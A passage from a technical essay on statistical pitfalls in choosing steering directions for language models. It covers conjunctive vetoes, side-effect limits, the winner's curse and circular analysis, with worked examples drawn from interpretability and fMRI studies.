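3. Since there is no addition effect, this happens at most 5% of the time.
4. Both tests cannot be significant more often than the addition test alone, so the chance of a false joint claim is at most 5%.

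The proof works for any number of tests and does not require them to be independent. This is useful because removal and addition tests use the same model and often the same prompts.

The error rate approaches 5% when one effect is absent and the others are so large that their tests almost always succeed. It can also be much lower. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), which describes software for planning experiments with several outcomes, gives the example of two independent tests where neither effect is real. The chance that both are significant is then α², or 0.25% at the 5% level.

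Berger and Hsu apply the idea to generic drugs in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*. A manufacturer has to show that its drug is practically equivalent to the brand-name version. It tests whether the difference between the two drugs is above a lower limit and whether it is below an upper one, and both tests have to succeed. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small trial could easily miss one.

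A side-effect limit needs the same kind of test, because the researcher wants to show that K is small. Suppose the estimate of K is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.02. The estimate is below the limit of 0.1, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.08 + 1.645 × 0.02 ≈ 0.113, so the true side effect may exceed the limit.

The common selection rule lacks the 5% guarantee because its vetoes use estimates instead of significance tests. A direction with no addition effect still has a positive estimated effect about half the time. If its removal effect is strong and its K is small, it passes the rule about half the time, so passing is weak evidence that adding the direction does anything.

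The guarantee also covers only a single direction chosen in advance. Suppose all 160 candidates had strong removal effects but no addition effect. Even with valid tests at the 5% level, about eight would pass both tests.

### The cost in power

A conjunctive rule can also reject a direction that really has every effect. The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If three independent tests each have 80% power, a direction with all three effects passes them all with probability

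0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The researcher would miss it almost half the time. The probability of finding it can rise to 80% if the tests tend to succeed and fail on the same samples. At worst, when their failures never coincide, it falls to 40%.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which concerns experiments on websites and apps, distinguishes between requiring every test to succeed and requiring only one success out of M. When one success is enough, each test needs a stricter significance level of α/M but no adjustment to power. When every test has to succeed, the significance level can stay the same, but each test needs more power. For an 80% chance of passing all three tests, each can miss a real effect no more than about 20%/3 ≈ 6.7% of the time, which means 93% power. This takes about one and a half times as many prompts as 80% power.

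*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes the option of using a more lenient significance level in each test. For example, if neither effect is real, two independent tests at the 22% level have about a 5% chance of both being significant. But if the removal effect is real and large and the other effect is not real, the chance of a false joint claim is about 22%. Researchers who choose candidates because they have large removal effects are likely to be in that situation, so they should use a more lenient level only if they accept a higher error rate for the joint claim.

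### How the strongest candidate gets lost

The more serious loss is of directions that are strong on one test and weak on another. Suppose candidate A has a true removal effect of 0.60 and a true addition effect of 0.05, while candidate B's effects are 0.35 and 0.40. These could be changes in the share of prompts that show the behaviour. Both candidates meet the side-effect limit and come from permitted layers.

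With perfect measurements, both would pass the addition veto and the rule would choose A. Now suppose the estimated addition effect has a standard error of 0.09. The chance that A's estimate is zero or lower is

Φ(−0.05 / 0.09) = Φ(−0.56) ≈ 0.29

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. B's chance of failing is negligible. In about 29% of studies, then, the rule discards A and the researcher reports B, whose removal effect is 0.25 smaller. This ignores noise in the removal estimates, which would sometimes reverse the order even without a veto.

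A larger selection set helps, but slowly. The table shows how often A fails the usual veto and how often it fails a stricter one that requires a significant addition effect (one-sided, at the 5% level).

| Standard error of addition effect | Prompts needed, relative to first row | A fails if estimate must be positive | A fails if estimate must be significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1 | 29% | 86% |
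| 0.045 | 4 | 13% | 70% |
| 0.03 | 9 | 5% | 49% |
| 0.015 | 36 | less than 0.1% | 5% |

The lenient veto therefore discards A fairly often and gives little assurance about the directions that pass. The stricter veto gives much better assurance but almost always discards A unless the selection set is very large. If A's true addition effect were zero, the lenient veto would discard it half the time, no matter how many prompts the researcher used.

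Neighbouring layers often have directions similar to A. Researchers usually score all candidates on the same prompts, so if those prompts happen to make A's addition effect look negative, they will probably do the same to its near copies. A near copy might still survive when A does not.

B is the better choice for someone who wants one direction that works in both tests, but choosing it over A would give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know what the behaviour depends on. A might be one of two components that the model needs together, as in the toy model of the previous section. Adding A alone to neutral prompts should then have little effect, so the veto would discard a necessary part of the mechanism because it isn't sufficient by itself.

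### Why a side-effect limit trims large effects

Stronger edits usually change both the behaviour and unrelated text more, so a side-effect limit tends to exclude the settings with the largest effects. K is zero without an edit and can never be negative, so for small edits it grows roughly with the square of the strength. The effect on the behaviour grows roughly in proportion to the strength. Suppose that at strength a the effect is 0.15a and K is 0.02a²:

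| Strength | Effect | K | Within the limit of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.08 | yes |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.18 | no |

A researcher with this limit would report 0.30. A strength of √(0.1/0.02) ≈ 2.24 would also meet it and have an effect of about 0.34, so part of the loss comes from the coarse grid. Removal has an even coarser grid, since a researcher normally deletes the whole component or none of it. One could delete a fraction f instead:

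x' = x − f r(r · x)

If removing the whole component gives a K of 0.11, then by the same approximation, removing 95% of it should meet the limit and have nearly the same effect.

Siu and colleagues ran their selection procedure with and without the limit, which shows what the limit discards in practice. For intrinsic hallucination, where a model's answer contradicts the text it was given, they tested five methods on three models. The limit changed the chosen setting in four of the 15 combinations. The scores are the average share of validation prompts without a hallucination.

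| Model and method | Choice with the limit | Score | Choice without the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding the main axis of variation | layer 14, strength 1 | 0.493 | layer 14, strength 3 | 0.655 |
| Llama, adding the main axis of differences between random pairs | layer 10, strength 1 | 0.433 | layer 20, strength −2 | 0.647 |
| Gemma, removing the mean difference | layer 6 | 0.404 | layer 12 | 0.518 |
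| Qwen, removing the mean difference | layer 9 | 0.593 | layer 7 | 0.629 |

The validation set had only 94 prompts, so the small difference for Qwen could easily be noise. The two Llama differences are harder to attribute to noise. In the first, the layer stayed the same and the strength tripled, much as in the example above. In the experiments on social bias, however, the limit changed the choice in only two of 30 combinations, so it often makes no difference.

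The limit also prevented harm. Without it, steering often more than doubled what Siu and colleagues call entanglement, a root-mean-square measure of the changes in other behaviours. Of 990 such changes in a breakdown of the results, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. The harmful changes made up 84% of the sum of the squared changes.

But a small K on everyday instructions does not guarantee that other behaviours will stay the same. Even with the limit, average entanglement in Llama exceeded 10 percentage points for social behaviours such as flattery, though it stayed below 2 points for reasoning in every model. Researchers worried about a particular side effect should therefore measure it directly.

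K can also count the intended effect as damage. A direction that makes a model answer in French has to change the model's predictions on English text, so a strict limit on K would discard the direction because of the change it was meant to cause. For a concept this broad, the researcher needs a different measure, such as whether the French answers are still correct.

Another way to reduce side effects is to make the edit only where it is likely to help. Siu and colleagues applied the edit to a prompt only if the cosine similarity between its hidden state and a reference direction passed a threshold. They dropped the side-effect limit for these experiments. For intrinsic hallucination in Llama, the procedure again chose layer 14 and strength 3, with the same validation score of 0.655. Across the hallucination experiments, this conditional steering usually worked best and added only a little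 entanglement. It worked less well for bias, because the bias prompts resembled the everyday instructions used to set the threshold, and the method often edited on the wrong prompts. A setting that fails a side-effect limit may therefore still be useful if the researcher can tell which prompts to apply it to.

### What a veto does to the claim

A veto also changes what a researcher can conclude from the surviving candidates. Suppose none of 160 candidates has any addition effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.09. About 80 candidates will have positive estimates and pass the veto. Their estimated addition effects will average about +0.07, a bias that the next section covers in full. If the researcher then picks the survivor with the largest removal effect, both tests will appear to support it.

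Removal and addition effects would appear to agree on any direction a conjunctive rule selects, because the rule discards directions on which they disagree. A paper that reports matching effects for ten behaviours has not found a general link between the two if it required a positive addition effect in all ten. Testing for a link requires comparing the effects across all candidates, including the discarded ones. A new addition test on the confirmation set can show whether the chosen direction has an addition effect, but not how often the two effects occur together.

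Vetoes also change the estimand from the candidate with the largest removal effect overall to the one with the largest effect among those that pass. In the example above, a researcher who reports B can say that B had the largest removal effect among the directions that passed, but not that the behaviour depends on B more than on any other candidate.

Researchers need to test removal on the vetoed candidates to know how many useful directions a veto discards. Suppose 100 of 160 candidates pass the addition veto, and 20 of those 100 have a real removal effect. The results for those 100 would be the same whether none of the 60 vetoed candidates has a real removal effect or all of them do. The veto discards no useful directions in the first case and 60 of 80, or 75%, in the second.

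Some studies run every test on every candidate before applying the rule, so they can publish the rejected candidates' scores without running anything more, preferably with the reason for each veto. Scores are missing only if researchers save computing time by skipping the removal test for candidates that fail the addition test. They can still run it on a few of those candidates, and one sycophancy study tested the removal of a direction that its own rule had rejected (see "Designing a confirmation test").

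### Separate claims, weighted scores and undominated candidates

The simplest alternative is to make separate claims about removal and addition. The researcher picks one direction for each effect, then confirms each on new data. In the example, A would support the removal claim and B the addition claim. To keep the chance of any false claim at 5%, the researcher can test each at 2.5%. The study may not end up with one direction that does both, but a weak result on one question no longer decides the answer to the other.

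A weighted score still gives one winner:

score = w × removal effect + addition effect

With w = 1, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.75, so B wins. With w = 2, A scores 1.25 and B scores 1.10, so A wins. They tie at w = 1.4. Because the weight can decide the winner, the researcher should choose it before seeing the scores and be able to explain the choice.

Errors in the addition estimates affect this score less than they affect a veto, because a small error shifts a candidate's score only slightly but can cause a veto to reject it. With w = 2 and independent errors of 0.09 in the two addition estimates, B overtakes A about 12% of the time, compared with 29% under the veto. But a weighted score can let one effect make up for the complete absence of the other. With w = 2, a direction with an addition effect of 1.3 log-odds and no removal effect would beat one with 0.60 and 0.05 on the same scale.

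Researchers who cannot justify any weighting of the criteria can keep every undominated candidate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A and B are both undominated, since A is better at removal and B is better at addition. Researchers would discard a third candidate with effects of 0.30 and 0.35 because B is better on both.

However, many candidates may remain. If 160 candidates have unrelated scores on two criteria, about six are undominated on average. Adding K as a third criterion raises this to about 17. Some will remain only because of lucky measurements. The researcher then has to test the whole set on new data, correcting for the number of tests, or explain why one candidate deserves more attention.

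### Requiring some tests but not all

A partial-conjunction test lets a researcher claim that at least u of m effects are real. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) attributes the approach to Benjamini and Heller. The null hypothesis is that fewer than u effects are real. The claim ranges from at least one real effect when u = 1 to all m when u = m. When u = m, the largest p-value has to be below α, as in the intersection-union test.

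With only two tests, removal and addition, there is no rule between requiring at least one effect and requiring both. As *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (2022) explains, the null hypothesis for two out of two is that neither effect is real or only one is. Partial conjunction testing becomes more useful when a researcher repeats the same test on several models or datasets. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) tests whether one algorithm beats another on at least u of N datasets. An interpretability researcher could similarly test in how many models removing a direction has an effect.

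Suppose removal tests in four models give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.30. A rule that requires an effect in every model would reject the finding because of the last one. A simple partial-conjunction test uses

p(u of m) = (m − u + 1) × the u-th smallest p-value

For at least three of the four models, this gives 2 × 0.012 = 0.024, which is significant at the 5% level. The factor of 2 is needed because if fewer than three effects are real, at least two are absent, and either could produce a small p-value by chance. This version of the test does not require independent p-values.

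| Claim | p-value |
|---|---|
| An effect in at least 1 of 4 models | 4 × 0.001 = 0.004 |
| At least 2 of 4 | 3 × 0.004 = 0.012 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 2 × 0.012 = 0.024 |
| All 4 | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 |

The researcher can work down the table until a test fails. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) explains that the last success gives a lower confidence bound on the number of real effects, so here the researcher can be 95% confident that removal has an effect in at least three models. This does not establish which three, though the p-values strongly suggest which they are.

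This method is less suitable for combining different kinds of test. If the three tests are removal, addition and a small side effect, a direction could pass the first two while badly damaging the model. It would be better to keep the side-effect test as a separate requirement.

### Training one direction for both effects

Instead of searching for a candidate that happens to pass every test, a researcher can train one to do so. Yu and colleagues did this for truth. They showed models simple statements, allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers, and adjusted a direction to minimise

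L = λ₁ L_add + λ₂ L_ablate + λ₃ L_retain

L_add is low if adding the direction makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements, and L_ablate is low if removing it makes the model answer "No" to true ones. L_retain is the divergence from the original model over 30 tokens of its answers to everyday instructions. The λs are weights, so this is a weighted score, and it is used to construct a direction as well as to choose one.

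In five Qwen and Gemma models, removing a single direction switched 98.6–100% of previously correct answers. But the reported success rate counts only removal, so it does not show that one direction achieved both effects equally well.

The loss also does not separate a direction for truth from a direction for the word "Yes". Adding a "Yes" direction would produce "Yes" after false statements, and removing it could produce "No" after true ones. These changes might have little effect on responses to everyday instructions, which rarely call for a yes-or-no answer. To separate the two directions, a researcher could ask the model whether each statement is false, which makes "No" the correct answer to a true statement. Passing both tests does not establish what a direction represents if the tests share a flaw.

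Yu and colleagues also trained sets of up to five perpendicular directions and tested 64 random mixtures from each set. In Qwen 7B, removing any mixture switched every answer, whatever the size of the set. In Gemma 2B, the average share of answers switched fell from 100% with two directions to 27.1% with five. A model like Qwen 7B may have no single best direction, because many different ones pass the removal test equally well.

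Training avoids the sudden cut-offs of a veto and may find a good direction that was not among the original candidates. As with the other trained directions described in the previous section, it also increases the risk of finding a pathway the model does not normally use. Because the training rewards agreement between removal and addition, that agreement is not independent evidence about how the model works.

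### Testing a sample of the vetoed candidates

A researcher who needs a veto to save computing time can still estimate what it discards by running the removal test on a random sample of the vetoed candidates. Suppose the veto discards 60 directions and the researcher tests 15 of them. If three have a removal effect, the best estimate is that 12 of the 60 do. If none does, the researcher can be 95% confident that at most nine of the 60 do, assuming the removal test would have detected them.

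The sample has to be random for this calculation. Testing only the vetoed candidates that look most promising is more likely to uncover a strong direction, but it does not give the rate for the whole group. A researcher can do both if they keep the two sets of results separate. At the 5% level, 15 tests of directions with no effect produce 0.75 false positives on average, so a single significant result is weak evidence that the veto is discarding anything useful.

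### When to require every test

A strict conjunction is right when the claim or the intended use needs every property. Someone who wants to use one direction to increase a behaviour on some prompts and suppress it on others needs both addition and removal to work. An edit for a product that people rely on may need a hard limit on side effects, since better performance on the target behaviour does not make up for false answers elsewhere. In such cases, it may be acceptable to reject some good candidates to avoid choosing a bad one.

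A conjunction also makes more sense for confirming a direction than for selecting one. During selection, a veto permanently removes a candidate based on a noisy estimate. On the confirmation set, the direction and the claim are already fixed, so the intersection-union test gives the joint claim its 5% error rate.

In the example, the researcher could test both candidates on the confirmation set, A for a claim about removal and B for a joint claim. If every estimate on that set has a standard error of 0.09 and the tests are one-sided at the 5% level, A is almost certain to pass its removal test. B passes both of its tests about 98% of the time if they are independent. A would pass both only about 14% of the time, so requiring a joint result from A would probably leave the researcher with nothing to report about the strongest removal effect in the study.

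## How searching many candidates inflates the reported effect

A researcher who reports the chosen direction's score from the selection set will usually overstate its effect. Each score is the true effect plus an error that depends on which prompts are in the set. The candidate with the highest score probably has a fairly large true effect, but its error probably also raised its score. This overstatement is called selection bias, or the winner's curse.

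### The best of 160 directions with no effect

The bias is easiest to calculate when none of the candidates has any effect. Suppose a researcher tests 160 directions on 32 prompts, the behaviour occurs about half the time regardless of the edit, and the errors in the 160 scores are independent.

1. A rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 32, this is 0.088.
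2. The chance that one candidate's error is below z standard errors is Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution.
3. The chance that all 160 errors are below z is Φ(z)¹⁶⁰. For z = 2 this is 0.977¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.025, so the highest error exceeds two standard errors in about 97.5% of studies.
4. Averaging over this distribution numerically puts the highest error at about 2.67 standard errors.
5. The winner therefore appears to have an effect of 2.67 × 0.088 ≈ 0.24.

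The edit seems to raise the rate of the behaviour from 50% to 74%, although it has no effect. A researcher who didn't account for the search would calculate a p-value of about 0.004. Measuring the unedited rate on the same prompts doesn't correct this, because an error in that rate shifts all 160 scores equally and doesn't change the top score's lead over the others.

The next table gives the expected bias for other searches, including the 480 directions and 2,880 addition edits counted in the first section.

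| Independent candidates | Highest error, in standard errors | Apparent effect, 32 prompts | Apparent effect, 128 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 2.67 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 480 | 3.02 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 2,880 | 3.53 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The bias comes mostly from small selection sets and grows slowly with the number of candidates. Trying 18 times as many candidates raises it by only a third, while using four times as many selection prompts halves it.

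Searching many candidates also inflates probe scores. With 100 examples of each label, the AUROC of a useless direction has a standard error of about 0.041, so the best of 160 independent useless directions should reach about 0.61.

Selection bias is worst when many candidates are about equally good, and it shrinks when one is far better than the rest. If one direction has a true effect of 0.45 and the others have none, that direction scores highest almost every time, so luck has little influence on the choice.

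### Similar candidates, and how to estimate the bias

The scores of neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, so real candidates are not independent. Suppose the 32 layers fall into groups of eight neighbours, and the layers in each group always have the same score at a given token position. The 160 candidates from 32 layers and five token positions are then equivalent to 20 independent ones, and the expected bias falls from 2.67 to 1.87 standard errors, or about 0.17.

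If instead every pair of candidates has errors with correlation r, the expected bias is 2.67 × √(1 − r) standard errors. At r = 0.9 this is about 0.84 standard errors, or 0.07 on the score's scale. The bias is smaller because the shared part of the error moves every score equally and so does not affect which candidate scores highest. A shared error can still distort the result of a single study, but it is as likely to lower the highest score as to raise it.

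Nobody knows these correlations in advance, but a researcher can estimate the bias by resampling the selection data:

1. For each candidate, record the change in behaviour on each prompt, then subtract the candidate's average change. Every candidate now has an average effect of zero.
2. Draw 32 prompts at random with replacement, keeping all 160 values for a prompt together so that the correlations survive.
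3. Average the values for each candidate, apply the selection rule and record the winner's score.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and average the recorded scores.

For probes, shuffling the labels serves the same purpose if the researcher records only the best AUROC from each shuffle. If the candidates were extracted from the same examples, the researcher also has to repeat the extraction after each shuffle.

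Both methods estimate the bias for a search in which no candidate has an effect. When some effects are real, the bias is no larger than this on average, because the winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates. Subtracting the estimate from the winner's score would therefore usually overcorrect. The next section covers better methods.

### The bias from a veto

A veto can bias the removal estimate even though it uses only the addition test. Let X be the error in a candidate's removal estimate and Y the error in its addition estimate, both in standard errors and with correlation ρ. For normal errors,

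X = ρY + U

where U is unrelated to Y. If the true addition effect is zero, the candidate passes the veto when Y is positive. The average of a standard normal variable, given that it is positive, is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8. The average removal error among the survivors is therefore 0.8ρ standard errors. With ρ = 0.5 and a standard error of 0.088, passing the veto raises the expected removal estimate by 0.035.

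The addition estimates of the survivors are too high by the full 0.8 standard errors. This explains the bias of +0.07 in the previous section, where the standard error was 0.09. A stricter veto increases both biases. If the addition effect must be significant at the one-sided 5% level, the removal bias for a candidate without an addition effect rises to about 2.1ρ standard errors. For a candidate whose true addition effect is two standard errors, the lenient veto biases the removal estimate by only about 0.06ρ standard errors, because such a candidate nearly always passes.

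These figures describe an average survivor. The veto only removes candidates, so it cannot raise the winner's removal score. If ρ is zero, the best of about 80 survivors should score 2.43 standard errors by luck alone. As ρ approaches 1, the candidates with the luckiest removal scores all survive, and the expected best score returns to 2.67. Calculating the bias from the number of survivors can therefore underestimate it.

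Choosing a direction by its removal effect also inflates its estimated addition effect, by about 2.67ρ standard errors even without a veto. At ρ = 0.5, this raises the estimate by 0.12, which could easily make a direction with no addition effect appear to pass both tests.

The correlation can be positive or negative. If the selection set happens to contain many prompts on which any edit has a large effect, both estimates rise. But the removal effect is the unedited rate minus the rate after removal, and the addition effect is the rate after addition minus the unedited rate, so if both tests use the same unedited rate, an error in it raises one estimate and lowers the other. If the three rates have independent errors of equal size, ρ is −0.5, and the veto lowers the removal estimate.

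*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar problem in brain imaging. Selecting brain regions by their total response to two stimuli, A + B, can bias a later test of the difference, A − B, even though the selection looks harmless. If the data contain more trials of A than of B, the estimate for B is noisier, so the selection favours regions where noise has raised that estimate. This biases the difference downwards.

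Using separate prompts for the removal and addition tests, and measuring the unedited rate separately on each set, makes the errors independent. Then ρ is zero, and whether a candidate passes the veto does not depend on its removal error. Many studies already use different prompts for the two tests. However, separate prompts do not correct the bias from picking the highest removal score, and splitting a fixed set of prompts in half raises each standard error by 41%.

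### Searches missing from the count

The number of candidates reported in a paper often understates the size of the search. Each choice in the table is harmless if the researcher makes it in advance, but it enlarges the search if the researcher tries several options and keeps the one with the best result.

| Choice | How it can become a hidden search |
|---|---|
| Layer | Testing every layer but describing only the one that worked |
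| Token | Moving the edit from the last prompt token to the answer tokens after a weak result |
| Strength | Raising the strength until the behaviour changes |
| Prompt template | Rewording the question until the edit works |
| Judge | Replacing a keyword check with a language model that counts more answers as successes |
| Metric | Switching from the rate of the behaviour to log-odds because the change looks larger |
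| Threshold | Setting a cut-off after seeing which candidates it keeps, as with the 0.80 threshold in the necessity check for safety probes |

Even someone testing a single direction can introduce a large bias by trying several analyses and reporting the one with the highest result. Two templates, two judges and three metrics give 12 analyses. If their errors were independent, the highest result would be 1.63 standard errors too high on average, or 0.14 for a rate measured on 32 prompts. The actual bias is smaller because the analyses share much of their data, but it isn't zero.

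Researchers can inflate an effect this way without intending to mislead. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022) describes how researchers alternate for months between preliminary plots and tests until they lose track of which came first. It cites an early study in which the researchers openly stated that they chose their time windows after looking at the differences between conditions.

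The choice of prompts can be circular too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* (2019) gives the example of neurons that show no overall response to a treatment. Researchers split them by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet neurons became more active while the active ones became quieter. Noise in the first measurement would produce the same pattern without any treatment.

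A removal test can go wrong in the same way if the model samples its answers at random. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts half the time. A researcher runs it once, keeps the roughly 50 prompts it refused, and then removes a direction that has no effect. The model now refuses about 25 of the 50, so the removal seems to have cut the refusal rate from 100% to 50%. Running the unedited model again on the same 50 prompts would also give a rate of about 50%, which would show that the removal didn't cause the drop.

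### How much analytic choices change a circuit

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much a conclusion can depend on such choices. A circuit is a set of connections between a network's components that is supposed to account for a behaviour. A discovery method finds circuits by scoring every connection and keeping the ones that seem most important. Mahale searched the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small for circuits behind the name-completion task.

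Mahale registered the plan before the main run. It combined seven discovery objectives, seven ways to replace a component's value, up to four kinds of altered prompt, four metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt templates and five samples of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about its size and whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers.

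Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, that the circuit is large and in early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The second most common, that it is small and in late layers, came from 28.5%. Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement the most, to 59.4%. Fixing the sample of prompts hardly changed it.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. This comparison better measures disagreement about location. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits got about 51% of examples right. Many researchers would reject such circuits before drawing conclusions. The study covers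 one model and one task, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but it is good evidence that someone free to choose the settings after seeing the results could support quite different claims.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied how circuits change with both the data and the settings. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: name completion, matching verbs to nouns, and predicting a year later than a given one. They resampled the original dataset with replacement to make 100 datasets, ran the whole discovery procedure on each, and compared the circuits by Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

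The average index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The index was higher for new datasets from the same generator (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799), so resampling may exaggerate how much a circuit would change with a new sample.

Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to the scores of individual connections. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean, and a common gradient-based approximation often had a standard deviation larger than its mean. Averaging over 100 independent inputs reduces a standard deviation of half the mean to a standard error of 5% of the mean. But even a small error can move a connection across the cut-off if its score is close to the cut-off, and a circuit may have many such connections.

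The choice of settings also affected which circuit was found. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one change of settings cut the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.086. These circuits had only 10 to 33 connections, so a few differences could change the overlap a lot. Six of the seven settings had nearly the same error in reproducing the model's answers, about 0.20, so a researcher would have had little reason to prefer one of their circuits based on error.

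Circuits with different connections can share a mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits differed in their connections, but in all models except the smallest, a core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Mahale's circuits, by contrast, agreed barely more than chance on which examples they got right, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies used different tasks and discovery methods, so both findings may be correct.

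The percentages from circuits do not apply to directions, because a circuit requires thousands of decisions about which connections to keep, and small errors can change many of them. Finding a direction usually requires one choice among a few hundred candidates, and moving from layer 14 to layer 15 may give almost the same vector. But both methods score components on a limited set of prompts and keep the best, and both depend on the metrics and replacement values used. There is a hint of this for directions in Siu and colleagues' results, where adding a side-effect limit once moved the chosen edit from layer 20 to layer 10 and reversed the sign of its strength.

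A researcher can run a similar check by repeating the selection on resampled prompts and with other reasonable settings. The most informative results to report would be how often the same layer is selected, the cosine similarity between the selected directions, and how much their effects differ. Frequent changes of layer matter little if the directions are nearly parallel and have the same effect.

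### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists debated this problem in 2009. A functional MRI (fMRI) scan measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers often searched all the voxels for those that responded as they hoped, then used the same data to report how strong the response was. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call this circular analysis. They examined 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 42% of them. Another 14% gave too little detail to tell.

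In their first demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged them in one of two ways. They selected voxels using all the data, and only then divided the data into a training half and a test half. A classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equally good results on random numbers. When they selected voxels using only the training half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by choosing a layer using all the examples and then cross-validating a probe at that layer.

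Their second demonstration shows that selection can bias a later test even when the selected region has a real effect. They simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to C or D, and selected voxels by the difference between A and D, with a proper correction for the number of voxels. A test of A against B in the selected voxels should have been significant in 5% of simulations, but it was significant in 20 out of 100. The selection found a truly active region, but it also favoured voxels where noise raised the response to A.

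Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, investigated correlations between brain activity and behaviour that seemed too high. Noise in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate. With a reliability of about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for brain activity, even a perfect relationship should give a correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75. Many papers reported higher correlations. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated theirs, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the behaviour and then reported the correlation from the same data.

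To illustrate the problem, Vul and colleagues correlated temperatures at a weather station in Alaska with 3,315 securities on the New York Stock Exchange over ten trading days. The strongest correlations alone averaged −0.87. For brain imaging, they recommended choosing voxels on half of the data and measuring the correlation on the other half, which then serves as a confirmation set.

The replies disputed the problem's importance more than its existence. In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, Nichols and Poline (2009) called the argument overstated and said that neuroimaging researchers already knew its main points, including the need to correct for multiple tests. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition”* (2009) described the problem as a type of selection bias that was neither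 new nor unique to fMRI. Other defenders argued that the correlations only illustrated significance tests and were never meant to estimate how strong the relationship was.

In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* (2009), Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists. But they pointed out that some papers had relied on the size of the correlation, including one that claimed a brain measure explained 74% of the variation in a behaviour, compared with 16% for a questionnaire. They also cited the only reanalysis they knew of, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 with independent data, reducing the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%.

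Critics also noted that the largest correlations tended to come from the smallest studies. Vul and colleagues confirmed this in their sample, even among studies that had avoided circular analysis. A small study needs a large correlation to reach significance, and researchers and journals prefer significant results, so published correlations can be too large even when each analysis is sound.

As in this dispute, researchers studying directions can confuse evidence that an effect exists with an estimate of its size. Even when a test that accounts for the whole search shows that at least one of 160 directions has an effect, the top direction's score may greatly exaggerate the size of that effect.

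### Overstating an effect and choosing the wrong direction

Selection can also pick an inferior direction. Testing the chosen direction on fresh data corrects an overstated effect, but it cannot show that another candidate would have been better.

Suppose the true effects of 160 candidates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.088, the same as the standard error on 32 prompts. Half the variation in the scores is then real and half is noise. The winner's expected score is 2.67 × √(0.088² + 0.088²) ≈ 0.33, and its expected true effect is half of that, about 0.17. The best of the 160 directions has an expected true effect of 2.67 × 0.088 ≈ 0.24. Larger selection sets bring the three figures together:

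| Prompts in the selection set | Winner's score | Winner's true effect | Best true effect among the 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 512 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

With 32 selection prompts, testing the winning direction on a confirmation set would correct its estimated effect from 0.33 to about 0.17, give or take the set's own sampling error. Because the researcher tests only the winner on this set, the result would not show that another direction could have achieved 0.24. A successful confirmation therefore supports the claim that the chosen direction has an effect of about 0.17, but not that it has the largest effect.

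A wrong choice can also come from the selection rule or the measurement, rather than from noise. A veto may have discarded the strongest direction, or the researcher may have used AUROC to choose a direction for editing. If the judge counts repetition loops as successes, it will do so on fresh prompts too, and the confirmation will appear to succeed. Using more prompts reduces errors due to noise, but fixing these other mistakes requires changing the rule or the measurement.

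## Valid inference about a direction chosen from the data

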